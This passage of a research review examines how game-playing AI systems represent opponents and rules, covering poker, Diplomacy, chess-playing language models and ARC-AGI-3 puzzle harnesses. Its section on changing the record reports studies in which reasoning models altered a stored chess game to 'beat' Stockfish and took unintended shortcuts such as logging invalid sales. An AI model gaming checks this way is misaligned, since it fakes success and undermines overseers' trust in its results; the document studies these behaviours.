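In the Kuhn example, the second player's range after a bet is ¼ jack and ¾ king, assuming an equilibrium player's bluffing rate of ⅓. Someone modelling the opponent who never bluffs would use a rate of zero and conclude that the card must be the king. Both calculations use the same rule, but the first takes its betting probabilities from the theory of the game and the second from knowledge of a person.

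DeepStack does not even keep its opponent's range from one decision to the next. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, explain that it stores two lists:

- its own range, which is what an observer who knew its strategy could infer about its cards
- a value for each hand the opponent might hold, estimating how much the opponent could expect to win with it.

Neither list changes when the opponent acts. Before each of its own moves, DeepStack works out a new strategy for the rest of the hand by repeatedly adjusting simulated play for both sides. This calculation includes ranges for both players, which a neural network uses to estimate the value of situations too far ahead to work through. The opponent's range comes from this simulated play rather than from the habits of the person at the table.

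DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 0.49 big blinds per hand. Professionals consider 0.05 a sizeable margin. To let it play at normal speed, its search included only a few bet sizes, so the proof that its method approaches an equilibrium does not fully cover the version that played. A program designed to exploit it found no weakness, although a better attack might find one, as one did in KataGo.

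DeepStack represents an opponent more richly than the tic-tac-toe search program does. It represents a player who holds hidden cards, cannot see DeepStack's, and draws conclusions from its bets, but it uses the same representation for every opponent.

### Looking for beliefs inside a network

A network trained only on records of poker hands might also learn to estimate what it cannot see. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. From the model's internal activity, linear probes identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and probes with an extra layer did so about 98% of the time. The researchers also probed for equity, a player's chance of winning, which they estimated by simulation. The probe's estimates had a correlation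 of 0.59 with the simulated values, so they accounted for only about a third of the variation.

This is weak evidence of beliefs about opponents. The type of hand follows from cards already in the record, and Kamel and colleagues do not report whether probes could also read it from an untrained network. Equity depends heavily on a player's own cards, so a network could estimate it fairly well without using everyone else's bets. The researchers did not probe for the opponents' cards or playing styles. They also report no interventions, so it is unknown whether the network uses hand type or equity to predict actions.

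*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three language models on a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players and 20 cards. Linear probes of the models' internal activity identified an opponent's card more accurately than the models did when asked. The researchers then changed that activity to represent a higher card, and checked whether the models played more as they did when the opponent really held one. One model, gpt-oss-20B, did so in only about half the trials, no better than chance.

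The same interventions worked better in simple repeated games, where the hidden fact was how often the opponent chose each of two actions. Play moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time. Yet in about 95% of these games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best response to the probe's estimate, so they contained useful information about the opponent's habits but used it poorly.

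### Cicero

Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, depended on predicting particular players. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) attributes Cicero's human-level play to combining language models with strategic planning.

Cicero used the board position and its conversations with each player to predict that player's likely moves. Its planning program adjusted these predictions to account for each player's interests, then chose a move that would do well against the predicted moves. Cicero also used the planned moves to write its messages. A promise by France to leave the English Channel empty could change both the prediction for France and Cicero's own move. In Steiner's terms, the prediction was a representation for the system, unlike KataGo's forecast of its opponent's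 next move.

Diplomacy gives a program more reason to form beliefs about the other players than two-player poker does. An equilibrium strategy in two-player poker is safe because one player's loss is the other's gain. Diplomacy has seven players, so that guarantee disappears, since several can cooperate against one. A player also needs allies and has to judge whether they will keep their promises.

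Cicero's model of other people was still limited. It had learned from records of human games how people tend to play, and it took account of what a player said in the current game. It did not learn one person's habits over many games.

### Language models and particular opponents

Language models can read a long record of an opponent's play, but high winnings do not show that they use it. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of two-player poker in series of 100. Within a series, a model could see all the earlier hands, including the opponent's cards. GPT-5.2 did best, winning about 47 big blinds per 100 hands. That figure combines adaptation to the opponent with general skill. Hiding the earlier hands, as Murgoci and colleagues did, could separate the two.

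*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tested the effect of notes carried over from an earlier session. With the notes, GPT-5.4 won about 115 more chips per session and Kimi K2 about 109 fewer. Each model played only ten pairs of sessions, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Notes about opponents can sound perceptive without being accurate. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Claude played 100-hand sessions of poker. Those allowed to keep notes wrote descriptions such as "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" and sometimes bluffed because of them. Only 31 of 56 such descriptions (55.4%) were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the other players, which is not significantly better than chance. More emphatic descriptions tended to be about players who differed more. The copies without notes scored zero for modelling opponents,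 but Lin and Hou judged this from the notes, so the score is weak evidence about what those copies could infer.

A simpler game lets researchers measure play and prediction separately. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used a version of hide-and-seek in which two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins it if they differ. Choosing at random breaks even against anyone. The language model's opponents were programs that learn during the game, so the researchers knew exactly how likely each program was to choose either action and what it predicted the model would do.

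Training the small model Qwen2.5-7B on good moves raised its average result as seeker against one of these programs from −13.5 to +2.3 points per 50 rounds. Random play would average zero, so most of this improvement could have come from becoming less predictable. A second trained version also played better than before, but its forecasts of its opponent were less accurate than a constant estimate, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052. The forecasting test used only six short games, but it shows how play can improve without an accurate model of the opponent.

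GPT-5.4 had a different difficulty. It often failed to work out from the record what its opponent expected, though it could act on that expectation when given it. In 54 decisions from recorded games, it chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's expectation, and 96.3% of the time when Xie and colleagues gave it the correct figure. Using the figure takes only a simple rule, which is that a hider whose opponent expects "left" should go right.

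Hidden-role games also test whether a model keeps track of what an opponent does not know. In The Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. The players give clues and try to identify the Chameleon, who, if caught, can still win by guessing the word. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini never gave the word as its clue but named it during the discussion in 70% of its games. In one game, after the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", a player correctly announced that they all pointed to rugby, overlooking that the Chameleon was listening. Caught Chameleons guessed the word in 63% of games when someone had named it and in 15% when nobody had.

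## Language models at chess: stating the rules, keeping them and breaking them

Any large language model can recite the rules of chess, because its training text includes rulebooks, lessons and forum discussions. That text also includes records of many games. When the model plays, it may be applying the rules it can recite, continuing patterns from the game records, or doing both. Experiments with small transformers trained without written rules show what a model can learn from game records alone.

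### Chess from game records alone

Karvonen (2024) built Chess-GPT, a pair of transformers trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, and described it in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Each network takes a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. The project followed the experiments on Othello-GPT, where the version trained on human games did far worse than the one trained on random play. Karvonen suspected that the human-game version had been trained on too few games, and used about 120 times as many.

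The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level. It was not replaying memorised games, since by the tenth turn every game in a sample of 100 differed from all those in the training data.

Linear probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. To check whether the network used this internal board, Karvonen picked a piece it was about to move and removed that piece from its internal activity, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. So Chess-GPT uses its internal board, although the edits were less precise than those in Othello and could blur the network's record of other pieces.

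Estimating how good the players are also helps a network predict human moves. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then added the difference between strong and weak play to the network's activity. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, adding the difference raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%.

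Karvonen suggests that a game record with 20 random moves looks like the work of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. If so, the network could have found better moves in place of some of its blunders. Training taught it to continue a game in the most likely way, whereas a player trying to win would have used its full skill from the start.

### Forcing an illegal move

A legal-move rate is an average over positions from ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for positions where their models would fail. They trained 24 transformers on six collections of chess games, three of random legal moves and three of purposeful play, using four training methods. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games.

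Balogh and Jelasity then had a program attack each model by playing White. Before every move, the attacker tried each of its legal options m and looked up the probabilities that the model would give to its replies. It chose the m with the highest value of

P(the model's most likely illegal reply | the game so far, then m).

The attacker played only legal moves, and it succeeded as soon as the model's first choice was illegal. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 games against models trained only to predict the next move. "Familiar" means the game started from an opening in the model's training data.

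| Training games | Start of the game | Illegal move against a random player | Illegal move against the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | Familiar | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million Lichess games | Familiar | 11% | 38–39% |
| 16 million Lichess games | 10 random moves each | 24% | 67% |
| 16 million Lichess games | 20 random moves each | 36% | 79% |
| 16 million Lichess games | 30 random moves each | 50% | 86% |

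These are shares of games, and a small error rate per move adds up over a game. If a fraction p of moves are legal and errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in n moves is

1 − pⁿ.

If each move is independently legal with probability 0.998, the chance of at least one illegal move in 50 is about 10%. But the attacker succeeds far more often than ordinary error rates would explain.

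The model trained on Lichess games was best at making legal moves when play began from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity think this is because good players use only a few of the legal moves in any position, so the model keeps reaching positions like those it trained on. Random openings remove that advantage, so the model's high rate of legal moves in ordinary games is weak evidence that it learned rules that hold in every position.

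No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models, especially those trained to predict all the legal moves at once, suddenly became unreliable beyond that length. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models lack an abstract representation of the board. But transformers often do badly on inputs longer than any in their training, so even a network that tracks the board well could fail because the game record is too long.

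Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the models use the board that probes decode. A second attacker chose moves that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible, and against most models it caused fewer illegal moves than random play. When it did make the Lichess model play an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. They conclude that the decoded board has little influence on most of their models' moves.

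The apparent conflict with Karvonen's edits may arise because the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, while Karvonen found it most clearly in the middle and later layers. A network could use its representation of the board in earlier layers and carry an unused copy to the last. Both results fit a network that tracks the pieces well but turns their positions into legal moves unreliably.

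### From illegal moves to expert ratings

General language models played chess badly at first. According to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a chess model based on GPT-2 lost every game against Stockfish's lowest level because it repeatedly made illegal moves. The Spectator's *LLM chess* describes a "cascade of elementary blunders and illegal moves" when people first set ChatGPT against Stockfish in late 2022. But a 2023 estimate rated a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 1750, better than many club players.

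Such ratings usually follow the Elo system, in which a player's expected score (a win counts 1 and a draw ½) depends only on the difference in ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. Ratings from different websites are not directly comparable.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves. Even so, ordinary language models lost 71.9% of their games by failing to give a valid instruction, and won only 0.7%. Reasoning models, which have extra training in working through a problem before answering, lost 24.4% for the same reason and won 45.4%. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, most of them close to the limit of 100 moves per player. It could follow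 the rules for a whole game but could hardly ever force checkmate. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium reasoning effort. At low effort, it reached a rating of only 758 against a chess program.

The same model won the first chess exhibition on Kaggle's Game Arena in 2025. Chessdom reported that the models had no tools and no software to check their moves. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Arena's chess rankings, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026).

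The independent benchmark chessbenchllm covers newer models. It gives each model the position, a diagram of the board and the moves so far. After an illegal move the model gets one retry, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The table shows some of its results from mid-November 2026, on a scale that approximates Lichess ratings for slow games.

| Player (reasoning effort) | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal at first attempt |
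|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | Jul 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
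| Random legal moves | – | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | Apr 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nov 2022 | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |

The best models now play at the level of strong amateurs and seldom attempt an illegal move. But by the formula above, a model whose moves are legal 98.2% of the time has about a 60% chance of at least one illegal attempt in 50 moves. A human player of similar strength would rarely make one.

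More capable language models have not always made fewer illegal moves. GPT-4 broke the rules on 13% of its moves, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a weaker model in most respects, did so on 0.4%. GPT-4 is presumably no worse at explaining how a bishop moves. The Instruct model was built to continue text, much as Chess-GPT does, rather than hold a conversation, so it may have relied more directly on the game records in its training.

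The ratings also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against eight chess programs. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to its rating in the table, but GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, almost 500 points above its rating in the table.

### Strong moves and good explanations

Bhaskar and colleagues' model, QUEEN, shows that skill at playing and skill at explaining can also differ in the opposite direction. It connects a Leela Chess Zero network to a small language model, which can use Leela's internal activity as it writes. The researchers first trained the connection on questions about the position, such as which pieces could give check. They then had the model explain the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, combined those explanations into one for the current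 position, and trained the model on it. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess.

QUEEN's explanations were weaker than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of chess concepts, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 3.61 for its own. The judge may have favoured its own style, but it also scored Gemini's explanations above QUEEN's, even though QUEEN's chess rating is almost 500 points higher. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can pass on mistaken descriptions from one round to the next.

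A model that often breaks the rules may still be able to use corrections. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested the small language model RedPajama on positions from checkmate puzzles. The model produced a legal move in only 19.3% of them. With ten attempts at each position, it found at least one legal move in 50.8%. When a chess program rejected its bad moves and explained why, the figure rose to 95.3%, though the program was then mostly responsible for keeping the moves legal.

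### Strange positions and new goals

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position and asked language models whether short openings were legal. Half of the 400 openings were legal only in ordinary chess and half only in the changed game, so a model that ignored the swap would get every answer wrong. The researchers also asked where the swapped pieces stood, to check that the model had taken in the change. GPT-4, then the strongest model, did much worse on the changed game than on ordinary chess.

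*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) varies how familiar the positions are while keeping the rules the same. The most familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. A second group came from 20 random moves. For the least familiar, the researchers scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board. They tested three generations of GPT models, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at their lowest reasoning settings. All the models attempted illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar.

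Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their best evidence that the models fail to generalise, since a bishop moves the same way in every position. Some of the strange positions may also be inherently harder. For instance, scattering the pieces can leave the player whose turn it is in check, which rules out most moves.

They also report that, without much reasoning, the models' moves in the strangest positions were no better than random ones. This comparison is harsh on the models, because an illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns' worth of advantage and the random player chose only from legal moves. The models played better with more reasoning.

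Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) compares models with people on somewhat unusual positions, taken from games that began with six random moves by each side. In December 2025, the best model found the right move in less than 40% of the positions. Five people each tried about 20 of them, and the best two found the right move in 75% of those they tried.

Networks trained only on chess depend on familiar positions too, but the rules carry over better than the strategy. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer to copy Stockfish's moves. Unlike Chess-GPT, it receives the current board, so it does not have to work out where the pieces are. The researchers removed all positions with, say, three white queens from its training data, then tested it on such positions and on two variants of chess:

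- In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The goal and the ways the pieces move stay the same.
- In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still aims for checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything.

The rules the network learned clearly applied beyond the positions it trained on. In full games, 99.9% of its moves were legal in ordinary chess, 99.4% in Chess960 and 96.0% in Horde. In the most extreme test, where White had up to 15 knights, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's preferred move.

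The network's playing strength dropped further. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a smaller transformer's rating had fallen from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960. Yet on Lichess, Mészáros and colleagues' network had almost the same rating in both games, 1550 and 1571. They suggest that its human opponents couldn't use their memorised openings in Chess960 either, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

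Horde, which changes the goal for Black, is a weak test of whether the network can adopt a new goal, because the input did not indicate the change and capturing pieces is also a good idea in ordinary chess. The network finished last in the Horde tournament. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and, according to the table of results, 45 as Black (the text gives 76, which is the total for both colours).

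In losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their own pieces, so habits from ordinary chess would be harmful. A general language model could read this goal before playing, as a general game player does. None of these studies tests whether it would then start giving its pieces away or only explain correctly that it should.

### Changing the record instead of playing

In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research asked language models to beat Stockfish, which is far stronger than any of them. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models including o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 altered the stored game in a substantial share of trials instead of losing it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried something similar only after a hint that normal play would fail.

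Altering the game record differs from making illegal moves on the benchmarks. The software rejects illegal moves, so they gain the model nothing, and they probably come from misreading the position. Altering the record bypasses this check and can produce a "win" without the model submitting an illegal move. A model that plays legally 99.8% of the time might still alter the record.

One reading is that the models did not grasp the rules as binding. A model may be able to state all the rules and usually follow them, yet treat winning as only a certain arrangement of pieces in a file. It would then be pursuing what Suits calls the prelusory goal and treating the constitutive rules as advice on how to reach it. On this reading, the models can state how the pieces move and what counts as a win, but they do not connect the two.

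Alternatively, the models understood that a win at chess has to come from legal moves but did not accept this restriction. Human cheats likewise know what the rules forbid, and they rely on other people believing that the result was fair.

The instruction may also have been ambiguous. Asking a person at a chessboard to win is clearly a request to play chess. Asking a program with access to a computer to defeat Stockfish could be the same request, or it could be a puzzle whose solution is to get around the software. Language models are given many tasks of the second kind. A model that treated the request as a puzzle would have misinterpreted what the researchers wanted, and its behaviour would reveal little about how well it understands chess.

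If ambiguity fully explained the behaviour, a clear prohibition should stop it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested something close to this in eight settings outside chess. In one, a sales assistant can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. All the leading models they tested took such unintended routes in most settings, Grok 4 most often and two Claude models least. Explicitly telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the task made this much rarer but did not eliminate it. If chess is similar, ambiguity explains many cases but not all.

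The same study compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of unintended solutions by 32% to 170%. This fits the difference Palisade found between reasoning models and others, but it does not show why the training has this effect. Rewarding high scores could weaken a model's regard for rules, or it could teach the model to treat every task as a puzzle with a score.

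A prohibition also cannot distinguish a model that does not grasp that the rules are binding from one that grasps this but does not accept them, since either might obey it as one more instruction. Researchers could instead show the model a game in which someone else altered the record, and ask who won. The first kind of model would probably accept the altered result, while the second would probably reject it but still alter the record in its own games. However, a model might also reject the result because it learned the right verdict from text, just as it learned to recite the rules. Researchers would then have to find out whether the internal activity behind that verdict affects the model's own choice of actions.

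## ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that come with no instructions, so a language model must work out both the rules and the goal by playing. In chess, by contrast, it has already read the rules many times. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, released the games in March 2026. The best language model at the time scored about half a per cent, and by November one had reached 100%.

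### What the player sees

At each turn, the player receives a picture of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, the current level number and a list of available actions. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player what the shapes represent, what the actions do or what completes a level.

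Each game is a program. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, describe such a program as a set of mechanics. A mechanic consists of a condition and an effect, such as "if the player steps on this tile, the key piece rotates". When the player takes action a in state s, the program applies every mechanic whose condition holds:

next state = s, changed by the effects of all mechanics whose conditions hold for s and a.

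The games involve no chance, nothing moves until the player acts, and the picture shows almost the whole state. A level ends when the player reaches its hidden goal. Later levels use the same mechanics in new layouts and get more complex.

The player gets much less evidence about the goal than about the mechanics. Every action shows something about how the game works, but in a game with six levels the player can confirm the goal at most six times. After the first level, several goals may fit, as "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the training levels of CoinRun. A new layout can help the player tell them apart. Unlike the CoinRun agents, whose training was over, a player here can notice that it reached the supposed goal and nothing happened.

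### Counting actions

The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions the player needs. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, give the rule for a completed level:

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the player's number. A player that needs no more actions than the baseline gets full credit, and an unfinished level scores zero. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. A player that takes 25 scores 0.64, one that takes 40 scores 0.25, and one that takes 200 scores 0.01. Later levels count for more in a game's total.

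A player that finishes every level but takes ten times as many actions as the baseline can therefore score 1%. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public ones.

ARC Prize has published 25 games with 183 levels in total, and keeps a semi-private set for official tests. It deliberately made the public games easier. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the semi-private set. Scores on the two sets are not comparable, although people often compare them.

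### From 0.5% to 100%

The table shows scores on the semi-private set. ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one call to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | – | 0.51% | – |
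| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* confirm the 100% for GPT-6.2. They do not state which harness was used, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the adapter score and gives the lower scores for the three newest models. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too, since it is far above the model's Standard score. Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness but behind it with the adapter.

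A separate competition on the platform Kaggle tests programs on hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires entries to run without internet access and prizewinners to publish their code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December with a score of 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires 100%.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That count includes the actions it took to learn how a game worked, so Astra can't have relied on long trial and error. The Atari agents, by comparison, trained on 200 million frames of a single game.

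### What the harness forgets

OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly in July and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI then ran the model in a set-up that kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same generic set-up for every company's models to keep the comparison fair.

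Pan and colleagues list Astra's scores on the public set, which makes it possible to compare the effect of a better memory with the effect of a better model:

| Public set | Official harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 100% |

Keeping the reasoning added 25 points for Sol and about 32 for Astra, which had no room to gain more. Switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points with the official harness and about 62 with the reasoning kept. The harness had a large effect, but the model's effect was about twice as large here. The two right-hand scores come from similar set-ups that may not be identical. News reports in September often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which counts the new harness's effect as part of the new model's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake, including in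 TNW's own coverage.

TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. A model set to "none" presumably has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's advantage in that run may have come from a fuller record of the game. Code execution may also have contributed. Pan and colleagues list the adapter run among the systems that can execute code, although ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions only memory.

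### One game, from guess to proof

Scores do not show what a successful player has learned about a game. Pan and colleagues' own harness, the Algebraic World Model, makes that learning easier to see by having a language model, in these tests Claude Opus 5, write its guesses as small Python programs. Each guess contains a claim in words, a statement of when it applies, and a checker. The checker takes a recorded move, with the pictures before and after it, and returns "true", "false" or "not applicable". After each batch of actions, the harness runs every checker on every recorded move. If any checker returns "false" or crashes, the model must revise or withdraw the guess before it can act again.

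A guess about a rule can fit what the player has seen and still be wrong. In an invented example, pressing a button changes a row of tiles from red, blue, red, blue to blue, red, blue, red. The button may move every tile one place to the right, with the last tile going to the front, or it may swap the first tile with the second and the third with the fourth. Both guesses fit, so the player presses the button again on a row that reads red, blue, green, yellow. Under the first guess, the row will become yellow, red, blue, green. Under the second, it will become blue, red, yellow, green. This press will therefore rule out at least one of the guesses.

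In the public game lp85, buttons move coloured tiles, and the player completes a level when every slot holds a tile of the same colour as the slot. Opus 5 made eleven guesses about four kinds of button, which the researchers call belts, stars, hubs and panels. The system then looked for what the guesses had in common and replaced all eleven with the single rule that pressing a button rearranges the tiles in a way that depends on the button.

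A rule that general might accept moves that the game would never produce. To check for this, the system tested the rule on records of real moves with slightly altered outcomes. The new rule rejected all 55 of the altered records that the eleven guesses had rejected, and 21 more.

Finally, the system translated the model of lp85 into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The finished model has six types of object and six rules, and it reproduces all 199 recorded moves. It also supports conclusions about moves nobody has tried. If buttons only rearrange tiles, the number of tiles of each colour never changes, so if someone repaints the only yellow tile, nothing can fill the yellow slot. Lean proves from this that no sequence of presses can win.

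The system's rules for lp85 meet both of Cummins's requirements for knowledge or belief, unlike the fixed description that a general game player receives. The system reasons from these rules, and it had to give up earlier versions when the record contradicted them. The goal is also separate from the rules in the model, so a programmer could replace the goal alone, as with EMPA in Frostbite. Pan and colleagues did not test such a replacement.

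### 283 rules for 25 games

Across the 25 public games, the system recorded 742 guesses and withdrew 143. It condensed the rest into 283 rules, typically about ten per game, and translated 220 of them into Lean. The Lean models reproduce a winning sequence for each of the 183 levels.

The researchers also froze the system's rules for two games and tested them on changed versions. On new layouts of lp85, the rules predicted the next arrangement correctly in all 4,160 cases. In ft09, the researchers altered a hidden pattern so that each click changed 110 or 146 cells instead of 38, and the frozen rules flagged all 4,031 resulting moves as inconsistent. This shows that the system could detect the change, but the test did not measure how quickly it would have learned the new pattern.

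A Lean proof shows what follows from the rules a system has learned, but those rules may differ from the game's. Pan and colleagues made two levels of the game sc25 impossible by allowing slightly fewer actions than the minimum needed to win. In all six runs, the system proved from its learned rules that the level was impossible. In two runs, the proof also gave the wrong minimum because the learned rules did not match the game. When the researchers told the system only that a win in fewer actions existed, it revised its rules and got both minimums right. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with ordinary coding tools, produced no proof in twelve runs.

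The system scored 99.9% on the public set, compared with 40.7% for Opus 5 in the Standard harness. Across all sessions, it used 24,604 actions, about 44% more than the human baseline of 17,135. Pan and colleagues emphasise the winning runs alone, which took 7,448 actions, or 43% of the baseline. That comparison favours the system, because in 22 of the 25 games the winning run came after earlier sessions with the same game, while the baseline comes from people who were seeing each game for the first time.

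### Playing like a physicist

Another harness, Schema, has a model write each game as a single program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues compare this to physics in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes code for how these change after each action, and the harness tests the code against the record of play. When the code matches the record, the model plans by trying actions inside the program, then carries out the plan in the real game. If the game does something unexpected, the model returns to the code.

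The models that wrote simulators for Lehrach and colleagues worked from a rulebook. In ARC-AGI-3, the only evidence is the record of play, so a program can fit everything so far and still lack a mechanic that has not yet come up. Even a correct program isn't enough for a high score, because the model still has to find an efficient sequence of actions (*Schema*, 2026).

In four configurations, Schema raised scores on the public set from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%. One well-known result, 98.98%, benefited from second attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Claude Fable 5 replayed every game with a score below 80, and the researchers kept the better score for each game.

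### Rules that nobody asked for

Schema and the Algebraic World Model both require the language model to write down rules, so it is unsurprising that it does. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in ARC Prize's generic harnesses is more informative. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

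Claude Opus 5 did something similar with a computer. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), the developer Jeremy Berman gave it a coding environment, a command for taking actions and a log of what had happened so far. He did not ask for any particular kind of program. Over the 25 public games, Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, totaling nearly 12,700 lines, and scored 96.2%. The right comparison is the model's 40.7% on the public set, not the official 30.2% that the article uses, which is its score on the semi-private set.

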